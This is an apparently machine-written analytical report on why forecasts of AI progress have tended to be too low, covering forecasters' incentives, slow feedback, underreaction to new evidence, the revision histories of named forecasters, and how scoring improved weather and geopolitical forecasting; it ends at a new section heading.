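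AI researchers have some reason to fear looking gullible. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many people accused the article of buying into company leaders' hype. By October 2026, Todd judged that about three of its numerical projections were on track and three or four had been too slow. An academic who saw those accusations might well publish a more cautious forecast. But some academics may have the opposite incentive, because predictions of rapid progress can attract attention and research money.

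Company leaders who are raising money have a clearer incentive to predict fast progress. If underestimating progress hurts them three times as much as overestimating it by the same amount, they should report the 75th percentile for a score and the 25th percentile for a date. For comparison, Marinovic and colleagues cite research showing that more optimistic stock analysts had more successful careers than less optimistic analysts who were equally accurate, and that analysts were less biased when they faced more competition.

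Todd found that leaders' six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. We would expect this pattern whether they were giving dates from the early end of their private range or were sincerely too optimistic. Leaders also see unreleased models, so better information may explain part of the gap between their forecasts and other people's.

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's wording suggests a probability above 50%, while some suggests only a substantial chance. Vague wording makes a wrong forecast less damaging, because a company can later say it only meant that the event was possible.

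That analysis, by an outside researcher, put the probability at about 6% for early 2027, mainly because METR's trend implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both in the spring. Anthropic may still be wrong about powerful AI, but the researcher's main argument relied on a projection that underestimated the rate of progress.

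Company leaders' incentives can also affect other people's forecasts. If a leader gives a date one year too early and listeners assume it is three years too early, the listeners' own date will be two years too late. Some LEAP panelists may have made this mistake about mathematics when they dismissed Demis Hassabis's prediction as publicity.

### Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

Hypermind, the XPT and LEAP all rewarded accuracy, yet many of their forecasters underestimated AI progress. Errors like theirs therefore do not require an incentive to please colleagues or avoid ridicule.

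The rewards offered to forecasters don't rule out an incentive to shade their forecasts. Hypermind's average prize was about $20, which few professionals would value above their reputations. The XPT also rewarded persuasion, and participants may have found it easier to argue for a forecast that others already thought reasonable.

We can estimate how unequal the penalties for overestimating and underestimating progress would have to be to explain the XPT's forecasts for MATH. The superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. Suppose that score was their true median, but they shifted their whole distribution downward, without changing its width, because they feared looking too optimistic. The penalty for overestimating would have had to be nearly ten times the penalty for underestimating (90.7/9.3). For the specialists, who gave a 21.4% chance, the ratio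 would be 3.7 to one. It is hard to see why superforecasters, most of whom had made their names in geopolitics, would fear looking too optimistic about AI so much more than people with reputations in the field.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, which also counts against this explanation. People trying not to sound naive about technology should have been cautious there too.

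Incentives may matter more in surveys about events decades away, because a reward for accuracy would take too long to arrive. But AI Impacts combines its respondents' answers into one curve, so a researcher has little to gain or lose publicly by giving a particular date. Company leaders, by contrast, make forecasts under their own names to investors and governments that may act on them.

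## Weak feedback and slow revision

Rewards for accuracy help only people who can find out how accurate they were. AI forecasters usually find out late, and sometimes never. When they learn that a forecast was too low, they may correct only part of the error.

### When experience improves judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting flawed intuitions, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree that experience produces real skill under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse in a neonatal ward has both, because infections show early signs and the nurse soon sees which infants fall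 ill. Forecasters of distant political events lack both, and Kahneman and Klein cite a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. The paper describes an early-20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

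People can also be skilled at only part of their job. Financial analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgments may make them overconfident about long-term ones.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but their point also applies to the many AI forecasters who use a spreadsheet. These forecasters still have to judge which trend to extend and when to stop trusting it, and they can learn that only from experience.

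AI progress meets the first condition fairly well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024 to mid-2026. This trend, with one change of pace in four years, is far more regular than world politics.

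People who forecast AI progress get much worse feedback than weather forecasters, who can check a forecast of rain the next day. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants waited three years for their first results, only four of which were about AI achievements, and will get the next batch in 2030. Organizers also seldom repeat a question, so forecasters usually have to apply what they learn from one benchmark to a different one.

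Some forecasting questions are never resolved. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could be used for persuasion. OpenAI dropped that risk category in April 2025, so Epoch AI recorded the question as inconclusive. Tests can also become too easy before a forecast is due. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 METR had no standard tasks hard enough for the best models.

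AI companies see their models' results before outsiders do. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Redwood Research notes that if companies don't release their strongest systems quickly, outsiders may be late to judge whether Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI has come true. During such a delay, outside forecasters can't tell if their forecasts are already wrong.

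AI forecasters have had misleading feedback too. GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend when it came out in August 2025, but Wiblin recalls that the public saw it as a flop. Some people wrongly took the disappointment as evidence of a slowdown, just before progress in programming agents surprised almost everyone.

### A forecaster who never catches up

Partial correction can produce a lasting error even when the feedback is perfect. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 10 points a year. One forecaster expects no further rise, and each year corrects half of the latest miss:

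new forecast = old forecast + ½ × (score − old forecast)

A second forecaster does the same but also estimates the yearly rise and adds it to the corrected level. This estimate starts at zero and grows by a quarter of each miss.

| Year | Score | Forecast from level only | Error | Forecast from level and trend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
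| 3 | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 39.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 60 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 70 | 50.6 | 19.4 | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 80 | 60.3 | 19.7 | 79.2 | 0.8 |

The first forecaster's error approaches 20 points. If the forecast is e points too low, correcting half the miss leaves e/2, and the score then rises by another 10, so the next error is e/2 + 10. This equals e when e is 20. In general, the error settles at g/k, where g is the yearly rise and k is the share of each miss that the forecaster corrects. Correcting the whole miss every year would still leave the forecast 10 points too low.

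The second forecaster's error can only settle at zero, because the estimated rise keeps growing as long as the forecasts are too low. After year 6 the forecasts overshoot by a little more than a point before they converge.

Even this method fails if progress keeps accelerating. If the yearly gain itself grows by 2 points a year, the forecaster has to raise the estimated gain by 2 points every year, but makes a revision that large only after an 8-point miss. The forecasts therefore remain 8 points too low. A single change of pace, like the one in 2024, would cause only a temporary error.

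Few real forecasters ignore the trend altogether. If they expect a rise of 5 points a year when the true rise is 10, only the missing 5 points add to the error each year, and it settles at 10 points instead of 20. Correcting only part of a miss is also sensible when measurements are as noisy as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model fits best for beliefs that can't be looked up the way a published benchmark score can, such as how fast AI is improving overall or when it could do most jobs.

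Forecasts of US interest rates lagged in this way. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that average forecasts were consistently too high during several decades of falling rates, probably because forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. For most other variables in the study, such as output and unemployment, the average error was close to zero.

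### Testing for underreaction

Forecasters underreact when they revise by less than the news justifies. Economists test for this by checking whether the latest change in a forecast predicts the error that remains. The test comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, and fits a line through many cases:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

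Both forecasts are for the same event, made at different times. If forecasters use all the news, the revision doesn't predict the remaining error, and b is zero. If b is positive, outcomes tend to be above the revised forecast after an upward revision and below it after a downward one, so forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. A negative b means they moved too far.

The slope, b, also measures how far a revision falls short. Suppose a group raises its average forecast from 40 to 50 when the combined evidence pointed to 60. It has moved half the way, so the remaining error equals the revision and b is 1. A group that moves a share k of the way has a slope of (1 − k)/k, so moving four fifths of the way gives 0.25. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of such slow revision in American and international surveys of professional forecasters and other groups.

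The regression can miss a perfectly steady lag. Once the first forecaster in the table reaches a steady pattern, every revision is 10 points and every remaining error is 20. Because the revisions don't vary, the regression can't show how much of the error comes from a and how much from b. Researchers need periods of faster and slower progress to separate a constant underestimate from a slow response to news.

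A group can have a positive slope even if its members aren't stubborn. Bordalo and colleagues ran the test on 22 series of forecasts from two surveys of about 40 forecasters each. The average forecasts mostly underreacted, but individual forecasters mostly overreacted. Both can happen because each forecaster responds to their own information and not to everyone else's.

Suppose, as in the herding example, that careful forecasters start at 40 and each see separate evidence, which averages 60. If they give that evidence half the weight, their average rises only to 50. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that people react to news about 50% more strongly than they should, which would raise the average to 55. Each person would then have overreacted to their own evidence, but the group's average would still be 5 points too low. Over many such events, b would be about −1/3 for an individual and +1/3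 for the group.

Individual opinions about AI can change within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take a decade to work. Two months later, after trying new programming agents, he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin spent that winter researching a video about why experts had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) later, and opinion had reversed by the time he published it. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on much the same trend.

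AI surveys offer little data for the regression, since it needs questions that people answered at least twice and that have since resolved. For now, the direction of successive revisions gives a rougher test. Forecasters who take full account of new information shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests underreaction.

### LEAP's panelists nine months later

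In spring 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first survey, held in summer 2025. The question was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

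The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters started lower than experts and closed about half of the gap. Their most common choice for the likeliest level rose from 7 to 8. The public's forecasts hardly changed and ended up further from the experts' than before.

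Most people changed their minds only slightly over the same nine months of news. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Of those who moved by more than a level, 15% of the total became more impressed with AI and 11% became less impressed.

We can't yet say whether these revisions were too small. The question won't resolve until 2040, and an average revision of 0.2 levels is hard to interpret because nobody knows how the gap between electricity and agriculture compares with the gap between credit cards and electricity. The next repetition will help more than the first. If all three groups move up again, and superforecasters again move most, it will look as though they were catching up with evidence they already had.

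### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have a much longer record. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that they gave up to January 2026. The last row subtracts about a year and a half, the change the project announced in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
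|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2018 median is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave by 2040, and his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

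Lifland's record up to April 2025 looks like underreaction. All five revisions were toward earlier dates, including one to 2035 in mid-2024 that isn't in the table. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, five would all go the same way about 6% of the time. In 2021 Lifland had discounted early dates, reasoning that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward them. After badly underestimating the 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU, Lifland moved the median ten years earlier, to 2050. By April 2025, further revisions had moved it another 19 years earlier. Kokotajlo made his largest changes before the 2022 scores came out.

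Kokotajlo and Lifland both then moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which does not fit a pattern of underreaction. Kokotajlo's first move to a later date followed an argument that Lifland had helped to develop, and he suspected that an apparent slowdown in the first stage of model training had also influenced him. Lifland moved later partly because the team corrected errors in its own model. In April 2026 they reversed mainly because AI was improving so quickly at programming. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one.

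On August 16 the AI Futures Project reported little change and somewhat more confidence. It had forecast the automation of programming in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to trust them more. He had some grounds, since he guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three used the same model of AI development. The team acknowledged that it may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed its views.

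Twelve weeks later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which implied that AI itself was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of that speedup below 4%. He had previously given even odds that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues all expected such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

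This revision could turn out to be too large, since its biggest source was METR's very uncertain estimate. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also made about six months of progress in three with its Mythos model, but Wiblin points out that the company's next two months were back at the old rate, perhaps because the gain came from Mythos being a much bigger model. But Lifland and colleagues didn't need to assume any further acceleration, because extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line also put the automated researcher in 2027.

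The team's model gave probabilities for a quantity that someone would soon estimate, as well as for AGI, so the team learned within three months that the model was badly wrong. Most people who publish a date for AGI make no such intermediate forecasts, so they can keep the same date for years without any result that clearly counts against it.

### Results that had already arrived

Some forecasts are too low because the forecaster has outdated information about the present. In April 2026, LEAP told its panelists that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Mythos Preview nearly reached their median forecasts for the end of the year while the survey was still open. Anthropic had been using that model internally since February 24, eight weeks before the survey began, and had announced it on April 7. Panelists could therefore have known that a stronger model existed, but not how METR would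 score it.

The outdated starting figure may explain much of the error. The experts' and superforecasters' medians matched METR's older trend extended from 1.5 hours. Extended from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, the same trend gives about 7 hours by the end of December. So panelists who had known about that result could have doubled their forecasts without assuming a faster trend.

Forecasters made a larger error about the present in a study of biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments only after 2030. By the time the institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of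 safeguards* in 2025, it and the research group SecureBio had already found that OpenAI's o3 could do this.

According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. When compared with each expert on the same questions, o3 outscored 94% of them.

This mistake affected how much risk the participants saw. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching the virologists. An expert who thought those abilities were years away would have had the lower figure in mind. Part of the fivefold increase therefore depended on a result that participants wrongly expected in the 2030s. The higher figure wasn't necessarily correct either, since o3 had not shown all the listed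 abilities and a troubleshooting test is not the same as laboratory work.

In August 2025 a research group called Active Site offered the Forecasting Research Institute a chance to get quicker feedback. Active Site was running a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome while the trial was under way. The forecasters also wrote down in advance how far each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Anyone can later check for slow revision by comparing how far they changed their estimates with how far they had said the evidence would justify changing them.

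### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The XPT's organizers hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of global catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations between accuracy and estimated risk that were close to zero for every risk, none statistically significant.

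The test was weak because the most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Luck on a few questions could easily have hidden a modest relationship. But in the AI Digest survey, too, respondents' accuracy in forecasting benchmarks barely depended on when they expected machines to surpass people.

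Long-run forecasts also depend on assumptions that benchmark scores don't test, such as whether people will keep control of very capable AI systems. Someone who underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in 2022 can raise their next benchmark forecast and reasonably leave their estimate of the risk of catastrophe in 2100 unchanged. Feedback from short-run questions may therefore correct only short-run forecasts.

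One of the next XPT questions to resolve is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favor the specialists' forecast by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09, and neither group will have learned much after eight years.

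## How scoring improved weather and geopolitical forecasts

Weather services have scored their forecasts for decades. A US intelligence research agency brought similar scoring to geopolitics in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Forecasts improved in both fields, but weather models also improved, and the tournament changed how forecasters worked. We therefore have to separate the effect of scoring from the effects of other changes.

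### What a score can correct

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, use a formula from the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler, which splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − resolution

Variability depends only on how often it rains. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability a forecaster states and how often it rains after that forecast. Resolution is how far those frequencies are from the overall average, so it measures how well the forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones.

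Suppose it rains on 20% of days.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Rain after each forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% every day | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 10% on half the days, 30% on the rest | 10%, 30% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| C | 20% on half the days, 40% on the rest | 10%, 30% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

C knows as much about the weather as B and could match B by subtracting 10 points, whereas A would need better information.

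### Rain probabilities in the United States

The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. This gave researchers uniquely large sets of probability forecasts to check, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1984). *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that US forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

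Their forecasts in that period had a skill score of about 31%, meaning that their Brier score was about 31% lower than if they had always stated the average chance of rain. (In the table above, B's skill score is 6%.) *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) analyzed almost 13 million forecasts that the Weather Service and two companies made between November 2008 and October 2010.

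| Weather Service forecasts | 1 day ahead | 2 days ahead | 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to March, 1992 study | 57% | 38% | 30% |
| October to March, 2008–10 | 47% | 41% | 33% |
| April to September, 1992 study | 37% | 24% | 21% |
| April to September, 2008–10 | 36% | 30% | 22% |

The 1992 figures come from a much smaller sample, so the differences may be due to chance. They don't show a large improvement in next-day forecasts.

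After four decades of scoring, the probabilities were still not perfectly calibrated. In the warmer months, the average forecast for three days ahead was 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap arose because the Weather Service's website left the probability blank when it was 0%, and usually when it was 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. Rounding also affected calibration. Bickel and colleagues found that adding five percentage points to next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have improved calibration.

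### How scores reach forecasters

Under the current rules in its *Verification* (2022), the National Weather Service compares its forecasts and warnings with weather station readings and spotters' reports. Forecasters can look up the scores of their own airport forecasts, but only their office's managers and aviation specialist can see everyone's individual results. Managers may use a very good score as one reason for an award, but they can't use scores to set the criteria for rating a forecaster's performance, because some forecasters face harder weather than others. Keeping individual scores private gives forecasters less reason to distort a forecast to protect their reputations.

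Scoring can lapse when an organization changes its equipment. *AWIPS Verify* describes a program that Cook developed after a new national computer system left local forecast offices with no way to check their forecasts. The program let forecasters compare their skill with that of the computer guidance.

Even weather services find scoring difficult. *Challenges of Operational Weather Forecast Verification and Evaluation* (Pagano, Casati and colleagues, 2024) draws on workshops and polls with staff from six countries. Participants described missing observations, measures that did not capture what users experienced, a lack of resources, and worries that publishing forecast errors would damage their agencies' reputations.

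### Hurricanes and better models

The US National Hurricane Center reports its forecast errors every year, and its *Forecast Verification* (2026) provides a database of individual errors going back to 1970. Every six hours during a storm, forecasters predict its position and strength at eight points over the next five days. After the season, the center compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm's path.

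Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so the center also runs a simple model based only on how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines skill as the percentage by which the official error is smaller than this model's error. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average official error was 20 nautical miles for forecasts 12 hours ahead and 162 nautical miles for forecasts five days ahead. Skill peaked at 72% for forecasts two to two and a half days ahead.

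Errors in forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Most of this improvement probably came from better models and data, because human forecasters add little accuracy to the best combinations of models. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts were about as skillful as those combinations. In 2025 they were slightly better than the combinations but slightly worse than a Google DeepMind model for forecasts up to three days ahead. But the human forecasts changed less between updates than the models' forecasts, which helps people plan evacuations.

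Scoring also contributed to this improvement because past errors can be used to correct new forecasts. One of the center's combined models weights its component models by their past performance and tries to correct their biases. The atmospheric scientist Cliff Mass (2018) describes the same method for everyday weather. If a model has always been too warm at a certain place and hour, software can subtract the average error. Mass showed that an automatic blend of corrected models predicted 12-hour rainfall better than human forecasters did. Because the correction is automatic, it doesn't depend on a forecaster's willingness to admit an error or risk looking bad.

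Some directional errors remain. In 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts tended to place storms too far to the northeast, and the error was larger in forecasts made further ahead. The season had only 13 named storms, so the error could reflect a few unusual weather patterns rather than a lasting bias.

### Experiments with feedback

Researchers can isolate the effect of feedback only by giving it to forecasters whose information stays the same. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Participants received different kinds of feedback before each session after the first. Showing them how their stated probabilities compared with how often the events happened improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high.

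Murphy and the Dutch meteorologist Harald Daan gave working forecasters at Zierikzee in the Netherlands feedback on their calibration, and found that it helped. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) summarizes their comparison of the experiment's first and second years. The forecasters also had an extra year's practice by the second year, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

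People who see only the latest outcome after each judgment may become less biased but more erratic, and the extra scatter can cancel out the gain in accuracy. A table of many past forecasts is more useful feedback because it shows the average error without drawing attention to the latest error.

### When the audience prefers a biased forecast

Bickel and Kim checked The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months in 2004–06. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts gave an average chance of rain of 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. In the warmer months, the forecasts were 8.6 points too high on average.

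A popular explanation is that commercial forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain on purpose. *Best Sellers* (2019), from the forecast-checking company ForecastWatch, says this protects them because unexpected rain annoys viewers more than an unexpectedly dry day does. If that is right, more feedback won't remove the bias, because the forecasters already know about it.

Bickel and Kim suggest a different cause, the forecasters' software. The Weather Channel's forecasters set the probability indirectly, by changing the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder." A program then adjusted the underlying numbers as little as possible to fit. Because the program counted anything up to 29% as dry, it seems to have treated all such probabilities as nearly equivalent. The 5.5% figure is therefore not proof that the company was trying to please its viewers.

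The Weather Channel's treatment of 50% is much better evidence. Bickel and colleagues report that the company avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would think the forecasters had no idea. But 50% is quite a strong forecast, since it is more than twice the usual chance of rain. In its forecasts for eight days ahead, the company gave 60% more often than any other probability.

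The first study had reported both problems. In the second, next-day forecasts were about 2 points too high on average, down from 3.4, but the company still avoided forecasts of 50%. The two studies covered different years and places, so they can't show that the first one caused any change. But we would expect this pattern if scoring removes errors that forecasters want to fix and leaves those they think their audience prefers.

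Public agencies sometimes accept biased forecasts too. Under National Weather Service rules, forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when missing one has serious consequences, as with fog at airports. A well-calibrated probability makes this unnecessary, since an airport can prepare for a 20% chance of fog without the forecaster calling it 50%.

### The intelligence tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, invited five university-based groups to compete at forecasting world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked.

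One group, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomized experiments within the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for 199 questions over the first two years. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to one of two kinds of training or to none. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to discuss questions in teams of up to 25. Other volunteers traded in a prediction market.

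The more effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend trends in continuous quantities, and watch for overconfidence. The other kind taught people to imagine more possible futures and warned them against predicting too much change.

The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in a question's first week and middle two weeks. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5 instead of 0.25.

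| Group | Year 1, first week | Year 1, middle | Year 2, first week | Year 2, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Superforecaster teams | – | – | 0.25 | 0.19 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 10% in the first year and 8% in the second. Working in a team without training lowered scores by about 18% in both years. The second-year figure for training may understate its effect, because some people in the untrained group had received the other kind of training a year earlier.

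Among forecasters who worked alone, those who could see other people's forecasts were more accurate than those who couldn't. This is some evidence against worrying too much about herding, but only for individual accuracy. If everyone moves toward the same number, individual forecasts can improve while their average improves little, because their errors no longer cancel out.

Every group in the experiment received scores, so the results don't show the effect of scoring alone. Participants could see their own scores and those of the top 10% in their condition, but the project paid them $150 in the first year and $250 in the second regardless of accuracy. The organizers did learn from the scores which methods worked and who was good at forecasting.

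### Which errors training and teams reduced

Training improved calibration and resolution in both years. Working in teams improved resolution in both years and calibration in the second. Forecasters were still somewhat overconfident, especially when they felt certain. When they forecast 100% early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time.

Mellers and colleagues' calibration charts don't show whether any of this reduced a directional error. The charts sort forecasts by confidence in the outcome the forecaster considered more likely, so a 20% chance that a leader would fall counts as 80% confidence that the leader would stay. Suppose forecasters always put the chance of change 10 points too low. They would look overconfident when they said 20% and the true chance was 30%, but underconfident when they said 70% and the true chance was 80%. The charts combine these errors,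 which could partly cancel out.

### Choosing the best forecasters

After the first year, the project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, into five teams and called them superforecasters. In the middle weeks of the second year's questions, their error score was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams. Much of their advantage came from better resolution.

The top 60 forecasters' results did not fall back toward the average, as they should have if the group had mainly been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports the same for a second year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. More accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning,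 know more about politics and be more open-minded.

The project did not choose the superforecaster teams at random, so we can't tell how much working together improved their members. Superforecasters also put in much more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. More frequent updating may explain some of their lead. Their skill was specific enough that they later did worse than specialists on AI questions.

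### Weighting and extremising

The project's best formula for combining forecasts gave more weight to some people than others, discounted older forecasts, and then pushed the result away from 50%. This last step is called extremising. A simple version raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ

If the average forecast is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising the odds to the power a = 2 gives 5.44, which is a probability of 84%.

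The extremised forecast of 84% can be right even though no forecaster gave that number. Suppose two people start from even odds and each find a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33, and get 84%. But if both people had read the same article, 70% would already be correct, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, so organizers need many settled questions to find it.

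Extremising corrects an average that is too cautious, but not a group that leans the wrong way. If the average for an event is 30%, the same formula lowers it to 16%, which increases the error if the event happens.

The Good Judgment Project produced the tournament's best forecasts in both years, and Mellers and colleagues credit the combination of training, teams, selection and formulas. Because the project used these methods together, its wins don't show how much the weighting or extremising contributed.

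### Many questions with short deadlines

Scoring worked best where there were many forecasts to score. The Weather Channel gave a same-day forecast of a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained 5.5% of the time. If those forecasts had been well calibrated and the days unrelated, chance would rarely have moved the frequency of rain more than about one percentage point from 20%, so the forecasts were clearly too high. With only 20 such forecasts, we would expect four rainy days, and chance alone would produce one or none about 7% of the time. Neighboring days and cities tend to have similar weather, which weakens the evidence from the 4,930 forecasts, but plenty remains.

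Forecasters and evaluators also have to agree on what happened, and even rain needs a definition. Bickel and Kim counted less than a hundredth of an inch as dry, and the Weather Service and The Weather Channel used different hours for the same day's forecast in much of the country. Geopolitical questions need more careful rules, which can produce surprising results. One tournament question was whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a confrontation. Lowering the estimate as time ran out had been sensible, but the trained teams' average score on this question was 1.44,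 worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

Because the tournament's questions had short deadlines, forecasters could learn from their results within the same year. Superforecasters' average score improved from 0.25 in a question's first week to 0.07 in its last, partly because the answer was often becoming clear by then. But questions were open for 418 days at most, so the tournament couldn't test whether the same methods improve forecasts of events many years away.

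## Corrections for biased official forecasts of budgets, projects and energy

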